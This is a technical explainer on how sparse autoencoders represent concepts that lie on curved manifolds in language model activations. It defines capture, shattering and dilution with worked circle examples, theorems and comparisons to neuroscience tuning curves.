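# Feature capture, shattering and dilution in sparse autoencoders, and how they are measured

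## Sparse autoencoders and concepts that vary continuously

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one to break those states into parts that a person can interpret. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few fixed directions, drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Many concepts, such as temperature or the year, take a range of values, and a language model's internal state moves along a curve or surface as the value changes. Capture, shattering and dilution are three ways a dictionary of straight directions can represent such a shape. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, defined the three together and proposed ways to measure them.

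### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this list has 4,096 entries, so an activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with these directions nearly but not exactly perpendicular. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually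 perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, an activation that contains one concept also looks a little like an activation that contains others, which is called interference.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect by training a tiny network to compress five quantities into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was rarely present, it represented more than two in overlapping directions, because rare quantities are seldom present at the same time.

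The linear representation hypothesis underlies this picture. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) separate it into two claims in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*: every concept lies along a one-dimensional line, and an activation is a sum of a small number of concepts. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, and the work on concept manifolds depends on that.

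### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sparse sum of concept directions, one would like to run the sum backwards and find the directions from the activations alone. An SAE attempts this in two stages. The encoder takes an activation *x*, subtracts a learned bias, multiplies by a learned matrix and adds a second bias. The result is one score for each latent, a latent being one unit of the SAE. An activation rule then turns the scores into the code *z*, in which most entries are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

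x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here *b* is a bias, *zᵢ* is the activation of latent *i*, and *dᵢ* is its decoder direction, a vector of length 1 that is the same for every input. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations.

The activation rule is where SAEs differ most. The older design uses a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and passes positive ones unchanged, and adds a penalty on the size of the code (an L1 penalty) to the training loss:

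loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on latent activations. The decoder directions have fixed length because training could otherwise reduce this penalty by shrinking every *zᵢ* and lengthening every *dᵢ* to compensate, without making the latents any sparser. A TopK encoder replaces the penalty with a direct limit, keeping the *K* largest scores and setting the rest to zero. *K* is the sparsity budget, the number of latents that may be active on one input. With 32,768 latents and *K* = 64, at most one latent in 512 takes part in any reconstruction. A third rule, JumpReLU, keeps a score only if it exceeds a learned threshold.

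These choices can affect which concepts an SAE finds in the same activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the region of activation space in which a latent can fire under each rule. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the others. Under TopK, a latent fires only if its score is among the highest, so the region depends on angle. TopK also gives every input the same number of latents, however many dimensions its concepts need.

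Under all three rules the code is never negative, so a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but cannot subtract it. Two latents whose directions are at right angles can therefore reach only the quarter of their plane between those directions, with the bias as the origin.

If concepts are directions, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, and the SAE finds those directions, then the natural reading is that each latent stands for one concept and its activation gives the concept's strength. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language companion to their paper, Bhalla and colleagues write that interpretability researchers at first hoped for exactly this. Some evidence supported the hope, such as latents that fire for the Golden Gate Bridge or for Hebrew script. It also made SAEs look useful in practice, because Bricken and colleagues expected a good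 dictionary to let people monitor a network for a particular concept and change the network's behaviour by adjusting one.

### Concepts that trace a curve

The days of the week are a problem for this reading. Seven unrelated directions, one per day, would lose the fact that Monday is next to Tuesday. A single direction numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday would put those two adjacent days farthest apart. A circle keeps each day next to both of its neighbours. If day number *k* is at the angle θ = 360° × *k*/7, its coordinates are (cos θ, sin θ). Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday are both 0.87 away from Monday, while Thursday and Friday are 1.95 away.

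A concept manifold is a low-dimensional curve or surface that activations trace as a concept's value varies. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of free parameters, and its embedding dimension, *e*, is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole shape. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because the angle alone fixes the point, but *e* = 2, because locating the point in that subspace takes both a cosine and a sine. A helix with coordinates (r cos θ, r sin θ, αθ) also has one parameter, but *e* = 3. Both dimensions equal 1 only for a straight line, which is the case the linear representation hypothesis describes.

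Bhalla and colleagues looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B by writing sentences that differ in one value, such as "The date is" followed by each of 199 years. They recorded each sentence's activation at the last token in layer 19 of 32 and plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. The days formed a circle and the years a helix. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Temperature and age formed lines. The loops probably come from the training text. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives the example of months, where neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, so the statistics of text already contain the cycle.

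### Evidence that the shapes matter

A model may never use a shape that appears in a plot of its activations. Moving an activation along the shape and observing the output gives stronger evidence that the model uses it.

Engels and colleagues did this first for circles of days and months. They wanted to exclude shapes that merely combine two simpler concepts, so they called a multi-dimensional representation irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. (Latitude and longitude might fail the first test, and dog breeds that each have their own direction might fail the second.) To search for candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century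 in GPT-2.

The researchers then asked the models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. In early layers, when they moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with an average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they swapped the entire layer. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it got only 8 of the 49 right, about what guessing would give. So finding a circle in a model is not enough to show that the model can calculate with it.

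*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width, which requires a running count of the characters in the line. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions held 95% of the variation among the averages. In those dimensions, the averages follow a twisting curve of intrinsic dimension 1. Replacing the model's position in this subspace with the average for another count changed where it broke the line.

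In the same study, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries fitted to predict the count, reached an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the count rises steadily along some direction, but the representation could still be a curve that also winds through several other directions, so a high R² doesn't prove that there is a single "count" direction.

Bhalla and colleagues ran their own interventions in Llama 3.1 8B. For temperature, they sorted the prompts into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved the activation of one base prompt in small steps from each average to the next. At each step they recorded how likely the model was to continue with words from "freezing" to "burning". These probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path, and the researchers report similar results for other concepts, including days and colours.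 Following the curve matters, as Goodfire found with a much simpler model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The car's position lay along a curve in the model's activations, and steering along that curve moved the car smoothly over the hill. Steering in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images or made the car jump somewhere else.

The weekday circle is the most famous example, but later work has made it the least convincing example of a continuous shape. Engels and colleagues had already noticed that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, though phrases like "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards the neighbouring day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether anything occupies the gaps. Adjacent days are 44° to 60° apart, but naming a clock time moved the activation by at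 most 6.3° around the circle, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed Llama 3.1 8B's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

Gupta and colleagues also found that smooth steering is weaker evidence of a continuum than it seems. When they steered at layer 28, close to the output, behaviour changed gradually around the circle. At layer 2 it changed in steps, with little movement near each day and rapid change between days. They accept that the circular arrangement is real but doubt that the arcs between the days mean anything. They have not yet tested concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. The weekday circle remains a good illustration of *e* = 2 but a poor one of a continuum. Temperature seems a safer example, because prompts can include the values in between, such as 50, 51 or 52 degrees.

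Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of "manifold" as "partly convention" and partly hope. The strict mathematical definition requires smoothness. They take this definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real activations satisfy it.

### Sums of points from several manifolds

An activation rarely contains only one concept. A sentence about a cold Tuesday in 1987 involves a day, a temperature and a year at once. Bhalla and colleagues model this as an additive mixture of manifolds:

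x = m₁ + m₂ + … (one point from each manifold that is active)

Only a few manifolds from a large collection are active on a given input, and each of these contributes one point. The cold Tuesday would be the sum of a point on the circle of days, a point on the temperature curve and a point on the helix of years. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace whose dimension is the manifold's embedding dimension. If these dimensions add up to more than *d*, the subspaces cannot all be independent, and superposition then involves whole manifolds rather than single directions. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues had proposed much the same generalisation in 2024, with activations as sparse sums of low-dimensional pieces in almost perpendicular subspaces.

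Bhalla and colleagues adopt this model because it defines the contribution of one manifold separately from everything else in the activation, and their measures of capture, shattering and dilution all build on that contribution. They do not claim that real networks obey the model. Under the model, a single activation belongs to several manifolds at once, so they have to sort the latents rather than the data points. They therefore could not simply use classical techniques for finding manifolds in data, which sort the points and assume that each belongs to only one manifold.

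Each point on a curve is a vector, so a sum of an SAE's latent directions can approximate it. If the SAE reconstructs activations well, its code must preserve the curve's geometry in some form. But each latent has only one direction, so representing a circle takes more than one latent, and the code could do this in very different ways. For example, it could represent the circle of days of the week with two latents whose activations vary together as the angle changes, seven that each fire for one day, or several dozen that overlap.

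## Capture, shattering and dilution defined

Such codes are easiest to compare on a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and plotted the arc on which each latent fired. Three idealised codes with the same numbers of latents can be checked by hand. Each latent is named after the angle of its decoder direction, so the 0° latent adds a multiple of (1, 0) and the 90° latent adds a multiple of (0, 1).

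### Capture

By the definition that Bhalla and colleagues give, an SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if there is a fixed group *S* of at most *e* latents such that

‖x − (sum of zᵢ(x)dᵢ over the latents i in S)‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold.

The left side is the distance between a point and its reconstruction from the group alone. The tolerance ε has to be small compared with the manifold's size for the definition to be meaningful. On the unit circle, a group with no latents reconstructs every point as the centre, which is a distance of 1 away, so every SAE would satisfy the definition at ε = 1.

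The group has to be small and the same at every point, properties that Bhalla and colleagues call "parsimonious" and "coherent". If the group could change from point to point, an SAE with a separate latent for every stretch of the curve would count as capturing the curve, because one latent would be enough at each point. The inequality also has to hold at every point, so a group that reconstructs most of the circle perfectly but misses one stretch does not capture the circle.

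The activations zᵢ(x) must change as the point moves, because the decoder directions are fixed. Goodfire compares the captured group to a coordinate system for the manifold, though not the most natural one, because its axes are straight and the manifold is curved. Latents outside the group may also fire, but the sum excludes them. This is useful when the same activation contains other concepts that need their own latents.

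In code (a), four latents point along the axes, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. For a point at angle θ, their activations are cos θ, sin θ, −cos θ and −sin θ, with any negative value replaced by zero. At 30°, the 0° latent's activation is 0.87, the 90° latent's is 0.5 and the other two are zero. The reconstruction is exact at every angle.

Strictly, code (a) fails the definition, because it has four latents and the circle's embedding dimension is 2. Two latents cannot reconstruct a centred circle, because their activations are never negative. Michaud and colleagues found a similar number in SAEs trained on synthetic points that also varied in distance from the origin. The loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably because the SAE used one latent for the positive direction of each axis and another for the negative. For such manifolds, "at most *e*" has to be relaxed to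 "about *e*", allowing for a factor of two.

### Shattering

When an SAE has more latents for a manifold than this, each latent can respond to a limited region instead of being reused everywhere, so that the latents cover the manifold jointly. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, a word that Michaud and colleagues had already used for their circle. In Goodfire's example from the temperature manifold in Llama 3.1 8B, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other.

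Shattering is tiling in which nearly disjoint sets of latents are active in different regions of the manifold. In its cleanest form, each region has one latent, and as a point moves along the manifold, one latent switches off and the next switches on.

Code (b) shatters the circle into eight arcs of 45°. Its latents lie at multiples of 45°, and each fires only for points within 22.5° of its own direction. A TopK encoder with *K* = 1 would behave this way if its encoder and decoder directions matched, since only the latent nearest to the point would stay active. A single latent can only produce points along its own ray, so the reconstruction is exact at the centre of each arc and worst at the ends, where the error is sin 22.5° ≈ 0.38. Averaged over the circle, the squared error is about 5% of the variance. This is a good code by the usual standard of reconstruction, but no small group of its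 latents works everywhere, and any two cover only a quarter of the circle.

The number of latents in a shattered code depends on the manifold's size. If the circle's radius doubles and the worst error has to stay at 0.38, code (b) needs 17 latents instead of 8. Code (a) still needs four, with activations twice as large. For a surface such as a sphere, the number of tiles grows with the area, so doubling the radius requires roughly four times as many tiles. Bhalla and colleagues relate the size of a shattered group to the manifold's volume and the size of a captured group to the manifold's embedding dimension.

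### Dilution

Dilution is tiling in which several latents fire at every point and the set of active latents shifts gradually along the manifold. Neighbouring sets overlap heavily, but no group of about *e* latents accounts for the whole manifold. Because several latents cover each region, the total number involved is far above *e*, often by a factor of ten, according to Bhalla and colleagues.

Code (c) has 24 latents at intervals of 15°, and each fires for points within 37.5° of its direction, so five are active at almost every point. At 0°, for example, five latents with activations of 0.21 each add up to (1, 0). Many other activations of the same five latents would give the same sum, so the code is redundant. Setting one of the five to zero moves the reconstruction by only 0.21, whereas setting the active latent in code (b) to zero removes the whole reconstruction. Any four of the 24 latents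 leave at least 60° of the circle with no active latent. Where only one of the four is active, it supplies about a fifth of the reconstruction.

The table lists the active latents in each code at three points.

| Code | At 0° | At 45° | At 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) capture, 4 latents | 0° | 0°, 90° | 90° |
| (b) shattering, 8 latents | 0° | 45° | 90° |
| (c) dilution, 24 latents | 330°, 345°, 0°, 15°, 30° | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 60°, 75°, 90°, 105°, 120° |

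Between 0° and 45°, code (c) keeps two of its five active latents, and by 90° it has replaced all five. Code (b) replaces its only active latent at each step.

The number of latents does not determine which kind of tiling an SAE has. If each of the 24 latents fired only within 7.5° of its direction, the circle would be shattered into 24 pieces, with a worst error of 0.13. The networks that Michaud and colleagues trained moved towards shattering, with each latent firing more sparsely as the number of latents grew. Overlap between active sets distinguishes dilution from shattering, but Bhalla and colleagues leave some room for judgement because they set no numerical limit for when the sets are "nearly disjoint" or overlap "substantially".

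Shattering and dilution differ in how precisely a single active latent locates a point. In a shattered code, one active latent gives the point's approximate position by itself. In a diluted code, each latent is one of several overlapping contributions to the local geometry, so one active latent narrows the position down much less. An active latent places the point within a 45° arc in code (b) and within a 75° arc in code (c), even though code (c) has three times as many latents.

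Other papers use these terms, though not always as precisely. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) defines all three as Bhalla and colleagues do. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses "shatters" whenever an ordinary SAE spreads a manifold over several latents, which would include dilution. It shares several authors with Bhalla and colleagues' paper, including Fel and Bhalla, so readers of both need to check which sense is meant.

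### The border between capture and tiling

Code (a) can also be read as a tiling. Each of its four latents fires on only half of the circle, and each half overlaps with its neighbours. At 0° only the 0° latent is active, and at 90° only the 90° latent, as in code (b). The 0° and 180° latents never fire together.

The formal definition of capture is less strict than its description in words. Bhalla and colleagues explain coherence by saying that the same latents fire for every input on the manifold, but no latent in code (a) fires for every input. The inequality fixes which latents may contribute but allows any of them to have an activation of zero at a given point, so code (a) still meets the formal requirement of a fixed group. A test of which latents fire together would also find that the two latents in each opposite pair never do, which is otherwise a sign of shattering.

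There is also a gradual path from one kind of code to the other. Suppose that *n* latents are spread evenly around the circle and every point uses only the two nearest to it. If the latents are φ degrees apart, a point *t* degrees past one of them needs activations of

sin(φ − t)/sin φ and sin t/sin φ

and the reconstruction is exact. With four latents, φ is 90° and the formulas reduce to cos *t* and sin *t*, which is code (a). With eight latents, each fires on an arc of 90°, and with 24, on an arc of 30°. Most people would call the code with 24 latents a tiling, but the rule for computing the activations is the same throughout, and nothing changes abruptly along the way. The only thing that separates capture from tiling here is how many latents one is willing to count as "about *e*".

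Real dictionaries can fall in this range. Gurnee and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found ten latents that respond to the number of characters in the current line. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. At most counts two are active, and interpolating between the two or three active latents reconstructs the curve of 150 counts well, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions. The latents tile the curve in the plain sense that each responds to a limited range. But the curve occupies about six dimensions, so there are fewer than two latents per dimension, whereas code (a) uses two per dimension for a circle. The active sets overlap too much for shattering, and ten latents are too few for dilution, which requires a number far above *e*.

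### Place cells and tuning curves

The idea of tiling comes from neuroscience. A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular area. One cell's firing shows only whether the animal is in that area, but the pattern across many cells gives its position. Head direction cells are even closer to the circle example. Each fires most when the animal's head points in one direction and returns to its baseline rate at about 45° to either side, so together the cells cover the circle with overlapping arcs of roughly 90°.

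A tuning curve plots a neuron's average response against the value of a stimulus, and one can plot a latent's activation against position on a manifold in the same way. The 0° latent in code (a) has a tuning curve shaped like a cosine with its negative half cut off. Theoretical work on neural networks finds similar shapes. Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, propose that localized responses emerge when neurons with non-negative outputs learn a low-dimensional manifold. The review *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) covers the case of a circle, where the tuning curves become truncated cosines as the number of neurons grows. These networks learn to preserve similarities between inputs, while an SAE learns to reconstruct its input with few active latents,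 so the result makes tiling in SAEs plausible but doesn't prove that it should occur.

Unlike a neuron, which is part of the brain that uses it, a latent belongs to a second network that researchers fit to the model, and a different dictionary might divide the same manifold differently. The choice of dictionary seems to matter little for the character count, at least, because Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes. They compare their latents to place cells and note that the ranges widen as the count rises, as in biological representations of number, but they say the analogies "are not perfect".

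Noise is another difference between neurons and SAE features. *Information Processing with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2000) describes a neuron's response as an average plus a noise term that changes every time the stimulus appears. Overlapping cells are useful in a brain partly because their noise can average out. An SAE always gives the same code for the same activation, so the overlap in a diluted code does not have this justification, or at least not in the same form. However, activations do vary for a given value of a concept. In Haiku, classifiers trained to read the character count from the activation had a typical error of about 5 characters.

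A tuning curve is almost flat near its peak, although people usually assume that a neuron represents the stimulus there. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) shows that which stimuli a neuron encodes best also depends on noise: those on the steep part of its curve when noise is low, and those near the peak when noise is high. In code (a), moving a point from 0° to 5° changes the 0° latent's activation by only 0.004, while moving it from 85° to 90° changes the activation by 0.087, about 23 times as much. A latent can therefore distinguish least among the inputs that activate it most strongly, which are the natural ones to inspect when naming it.

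Place cells in general do not follow "one cell, one region" either. Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, report that the cells have several place fields when the enclosure is larger than the standard laboratory one, so that only the combination of active cells identifies a location. Fel and colleagues point out that neuroscientists as a whole have shifted their attention from the single tuned cell to populations of cells that each respond to a mixture of things. Shattering resembles the older picture of one region per place cell, and dilution is closer to the newer picture of a population code.

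### Two ways to order the three regimes

Goodfire describes dilution as "conceptually in between" shattering and capture, and Bhalla and colleagues also call it intermediate in parts of their paper. But in their experiment with synthetic manifolds, the SAE goes from shattering to capture and then to dilution as the sparsity budget *K* rises.

The two orders are compatible because they use different criteria. Goodfire's order is based on how much different points on the manifold share their latents. Each latent fires on an eighth of the circle in code (b), about a fifth in code (c) and half in code (a). In the ideal form of capture, every latent in the group would fire on the whole manifold. By this criterion, dilution lies between capture and shattering.

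The synthetic experiment orders the codes by how many latents the SAE may use at once. Shattering (code b) has one active latent at each point, capture (code a) has one or two, and dilution (code c) has five. Raising *K* therefore does not move an SAE steadily along Goodfire's scale, because sharing starts low, rises as the SAE reaches capture, and falls again as redundant latents split the manifold. Ranking the codes by their total number of latents gives a different order, with capture first at 4, then shattering at 8 and dilution at 24.

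The correspondence with *K* is looser in practice than on a single circle, because *K* limits how many latents can fire for a whole activation, and all the manifolds present in that activation share the limit. The synthetic results at low *K* also fit the definition of shattering imperfectly. Bhalla and colleagues describe latents that several manifolds share, whereas the definition concerns how latents divide up one manifold. A latent could do both, for example by firing on one arc of a circle and one patch of a sphere.

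The choice of order affects how one would fix dilution. If dilution happens when *K* is too large, the remedy is to lower *K*. If it only means that points share some of their latents, it doesn't show whether to raise or lower *K*, or whether changing it would help. Bhalla and colleagues use the second sense when they report that the SAEs they trained on Llama 3.1 8B are diluted, since they place these SAEs between capture and shattering, so the label alone doesn't show that the SAEs had too large a budget.

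## When capture is possible, and why training often tiles instead

An SAE can capture a manifold only if its dictionary contains suitable directions and its encoder uses them consistently. Bhalla and colleagues prove exact conditions for capture, but their theorem assumes an idealised way of computing the code. Trained SAEs fall short of this ideal because their codes are never negative, and their training loss is often lower when they tile.

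### The recovery theorem

The theorem applies to a manifold of embedding dimension *e* and makes three assumptions:

- The dictionary contains *e* latents whose decoder directions span the manifold's subspace.
- The dictionary's coherence, μ, is below 1/(2*e* − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most δ.

Under these assumptions, an "idealized sparse decoder", meaning an idealised procedure for computing the code, captures the manifold at a precision proportional to δ.

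Coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions:

μ = max |dᵢ · dⱼ| over all pairs of different latents

It is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular and 1 if any two are identical or opposite. For a circle, *e* = 2 and the bound is 1/3, so the angle between any two directions must be between 70.5° and 109.5°. For a sphere or a helix, *e* = 3 and the bound is 1/5, so the angle between any two directions must be between 78.5° and 101.5°.

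A high-dimensional space can hold many such directions. Among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is only about 0.1. But a single pair of near-duplicate latents in the dictionary breaks the condition, even if neither is related to the manifold.

The proof compares two codes for the same point. Because the *e* directions span the subspace, there is exactly one way to write the point as a combination of them, with coefficients that may be negative. Suppose that a sparse procedure returns a different code, whose reconstruction is within δ of the point. The difference between the two codes must then nearly cancel out when decoded. Low coherence limits how much cancellation a sparse code can achieve, because latents outside the group point in directions too unlike those inside it. The total activation outside the group is therefore at most a constant times

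δ / (1 − (2*e* − 1)μ)

Each decoder direction has length 1, so dropping the outside latents moves the reconstruction by no more than their total activation. The group alone then reconstructs the point almost as well as the full code. The guarantee weakens as μ approaches the bound. For a circle, the denominator falls from 0.7 at μ = 0.1 to 0.1 at μ = 0.3.

The argument works only if the code comes from a procedure that finds sparse solutions. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can reconstruct the same point in many ways, some of which use no latents from the group. Bhalla and colleagues therefore assume orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical algorithm that repeatedly picks the latent whose direction best matches the part of the point still unexplained, then recalculates the coefficients of all the latents picked so far. A 2004 result by Joel Tropp guarantees that, at this level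 of coherence and without noise, every pick comes from the right group.

A trained encoder computes all its scores in one pass, without measuring what remains unexplained. Its coefficients also cannot be negative, while matching pursuit allows negative ones. So even if a trained SAE had a suitable dictionary and a low reconstruction error, the theorem would not show that its own code captures the manifold.

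The theorem also applies to only one manifold at a time. If an activation contained points from four circles, matching pursuit would have to find eight latents, and the same guarantee would require μ < 1/15.

The coherence condition also rules out tiling. In a space of *e* dimensions, any *e* + 1 directions have a coherence of at least 1/*e*, which exceeds the condition's limit of 1/(2*e* − 1) whenever *e* is greater than 1. For the circle, if a third latent lies in the plane, at least one pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more. A dictionary that meets the theorem's conditions therefore has exactly *e* latents in the manifold's subspace, with no extra ones to tile the manifold. The theorem shows that such a dictionary makes capture possible, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce one.

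### Non-negative codes reach only a cone

Latents can add their directions but not subtract them, so two latents can represent only points in the cone between their directions. Fel and colleagues similarly note that a ReLU would limit each group of latents to a cone instead of its full subspace.

For a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with no bias, one can calculate the best that two latents can do. Let φ be the angle between their directions. Points inside the cone have an exact reconstruction, and they make up φ/360° of the circle. For a point *t* degrees outside the cone, with *t* up to 90°, the best reconstruction lies on the nearer edge and accounts for cos² *t* of the point's squared length. The two edges together contribute another quarter of the variance. Points further away get no reconstruction at all. The share of variance explained is therefore

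φ/360° + 1/4

Two latents at right angles explain a share of 0.5. The share rises towards 0.75 as the angle φ between them approaches 180°, but never reaches it, because at exactly 180° the cone collapses into a line and the share drops back to 0.5. Pairs near the limit also need very large activations. At φ = 170°, the share is 0.72, but reconstructing the point midway between the two directions requires an activation of 5.7 from each latent.

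Covering every direction in an *e*-dimensional space takes at least *e* + 1 latents. With only *e* latents pointing in independent directions, the negative of their sum requires every coefficient to be −1, but activations can't be negative. Adding a latent that points along this negative sum makes every direction reachable. In the plane, three latents 120° apart are enough, and code (a) uses four.

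This conflicts with the recovery theorem. Reconstructing a centred circle takes at least three latents in its plane if their activations are never negative, but the theorem's coherence condition allows only two. Code (a), the report's example of capture, has a coherence of 1 because it contains opposite directions. No dictionary can both meet the theorem's condition and reconstruct a centred circle with an ordinary SAE's code.

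Offsetting the circle from the origin can remove the problem. If the circle's centre is at (1, 1), the whole circle lies between the two positive axes, and latents along those axes reconstruct it exactly with activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ. Both latents then fire at almost every point, which matches the verbal description of capture better than code (a) does. More generally, two latents are enough if the offset lies in the circle's plane and is longer than the radius. A perpendicular offset doesn't help in the same way, because the points then span three dimensions and need three latents.

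The SAE's bias could supply the offset for a centred circle, since the same two activations reconstruct it with a bias of (−1, −1). But the SAE adds its bias to every reconstruction, so when the concept is absent, the two latents would have to fire at 1 each to cancel it. This would be wasteful for a rare concept. The theorem's proof moves the manifold's offset into the bias and works with centred points. That is harmless when coefficients can be negative, but it discards the offset that could have made a non-negative code work.

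The limit also affects measurement. In the synthetic benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues, every manifold is centred and the SAEs have no decoder bias, so no two latents can explain more than 0.75 of a circle's variance, however well the SAE is trained.

### How an L1 penalty favours more directions

An SAE with four latents can already reconstruct a circle perfectly. More latents can still lower its loss, because the L1 penalty grows with the total activation. At 45°, code (a) needs two activations of 0.71, a total of 1.41, to produce a vector of length 1, because the two contributions partly cancel. A latent pointing at 45° would need an activation of only 1.

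Suppose *n* latents are equally spaced around the circle, with neighbouring latents φ radians apart, and the two nearest to each point reconstruct it exactly. The average total activation is then 2 tan(φ/2)/φ. The table also gives the average squared error when only the nearest latent is allowed to fire.

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Average total activation, two firing | Average squared error, one firing |
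|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 1.65 | 29% |
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 | 0.6% |

Going from four latents to eight reduces the penalty by 17%, and going from eight to 24 reduces it by about another 5%. The total can never fall below 1, so the benefit soon becomes very small. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the circle, the loss likewise fell slightly as they added latents, and the circle could take up dozens of them before the loss levelled off.

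*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves more generally that adding a latent lowers the loss even when the dictionary is ideal for capture, meaning that its latents form a perpendicular basis of the concept's subspace. The loss is half the squared error plus λ times the total absolute activation. The penalty makes the best code slightly too small, so wherever every basis latent is active, an error of λ remains along each basis direction. Along the diagonal between the *e* basis directions, these errors add up to λ√*e*. Activating a new latent along this diagonal adds only λ to the penalty per unit of activation, so including it lowers the loss.

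For a point at 45° on a circle of radius 1, with λ = 0.1, the best code using the two basis latents has activations of 0.61 each and a loss of 0.131. If a latent at 45° is added, the best code uses only that latent, with an activation of 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.095. The loss falls even though the new latent adds no dimension to what the dictionary can reconstruct.

Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary made of a basis and some duplicate latents. Rotating one duplicate towards the diagonal lowers the average loss, however small the rotation. This dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent need not settle there.

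The proof allows negative coefficients and uses the best possible code for each input instead of a trained encoder's output. It also assumes that the points uniformly cover a full sphere of radius *t* around the origin in the subspace, and that λ is less than *t*/√*e*. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. It shows that training would move away from the basis, but not how finely the final dictionary would tile the manifold.

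### How a tight sparsity budget favours tiling

A TopK encoder limits the number of active latents, which gives tiling a different advantage. Suppose an activation contains points from four circles. A code like (a) needs up to eight active latents to reconstruct all four. If *K* = 4 and each circle gets one active latent, the last column of the table applies, and the average error falls from 18% with four latents per circle to 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. If *K* = 8 and each circle gets two active latents, four latents per circle are enough for an exact reconstruction, so adding more cannot improve it.

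Fel and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between the sparsity rule and the data. They assume that each concept is usually absent and that, when present, it is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball in its own low-dimensional subspace. They prove that the most probable code minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each concept present. The penalty is larger for a subspace with more dimensions, but within a subspace it doesn't depend on the point's position or on how many of its coordinates are non-zero. This result motivates dictionaries whose units are groups of directions. An ordinary SAE's sparsity rule counts individual latents, so a concept with a *b*-dimensional subspace takes up *b* of them. When few latents can be active, the SAE can use fewer for the concept by representing each region of the manifold with a single direction.

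Their proof covers the matched rule, and they extend the claim to ordinary SAEs only in an informal remark afterward. That remark explains shattering better than dilution. Fel and colleagues cite the dilution found by Bhalla and colleagues as an example of a mismatched rule, but if a code saved budget by using one latent per region, several latents would not fire at every point. Dilution seems more likely when the budget is generous. When *K* exceeds what the concepts need, a TopK encoder still keeps the *K* highest scores, and nothing in the loss discourages several latents from jointly representing one concept.

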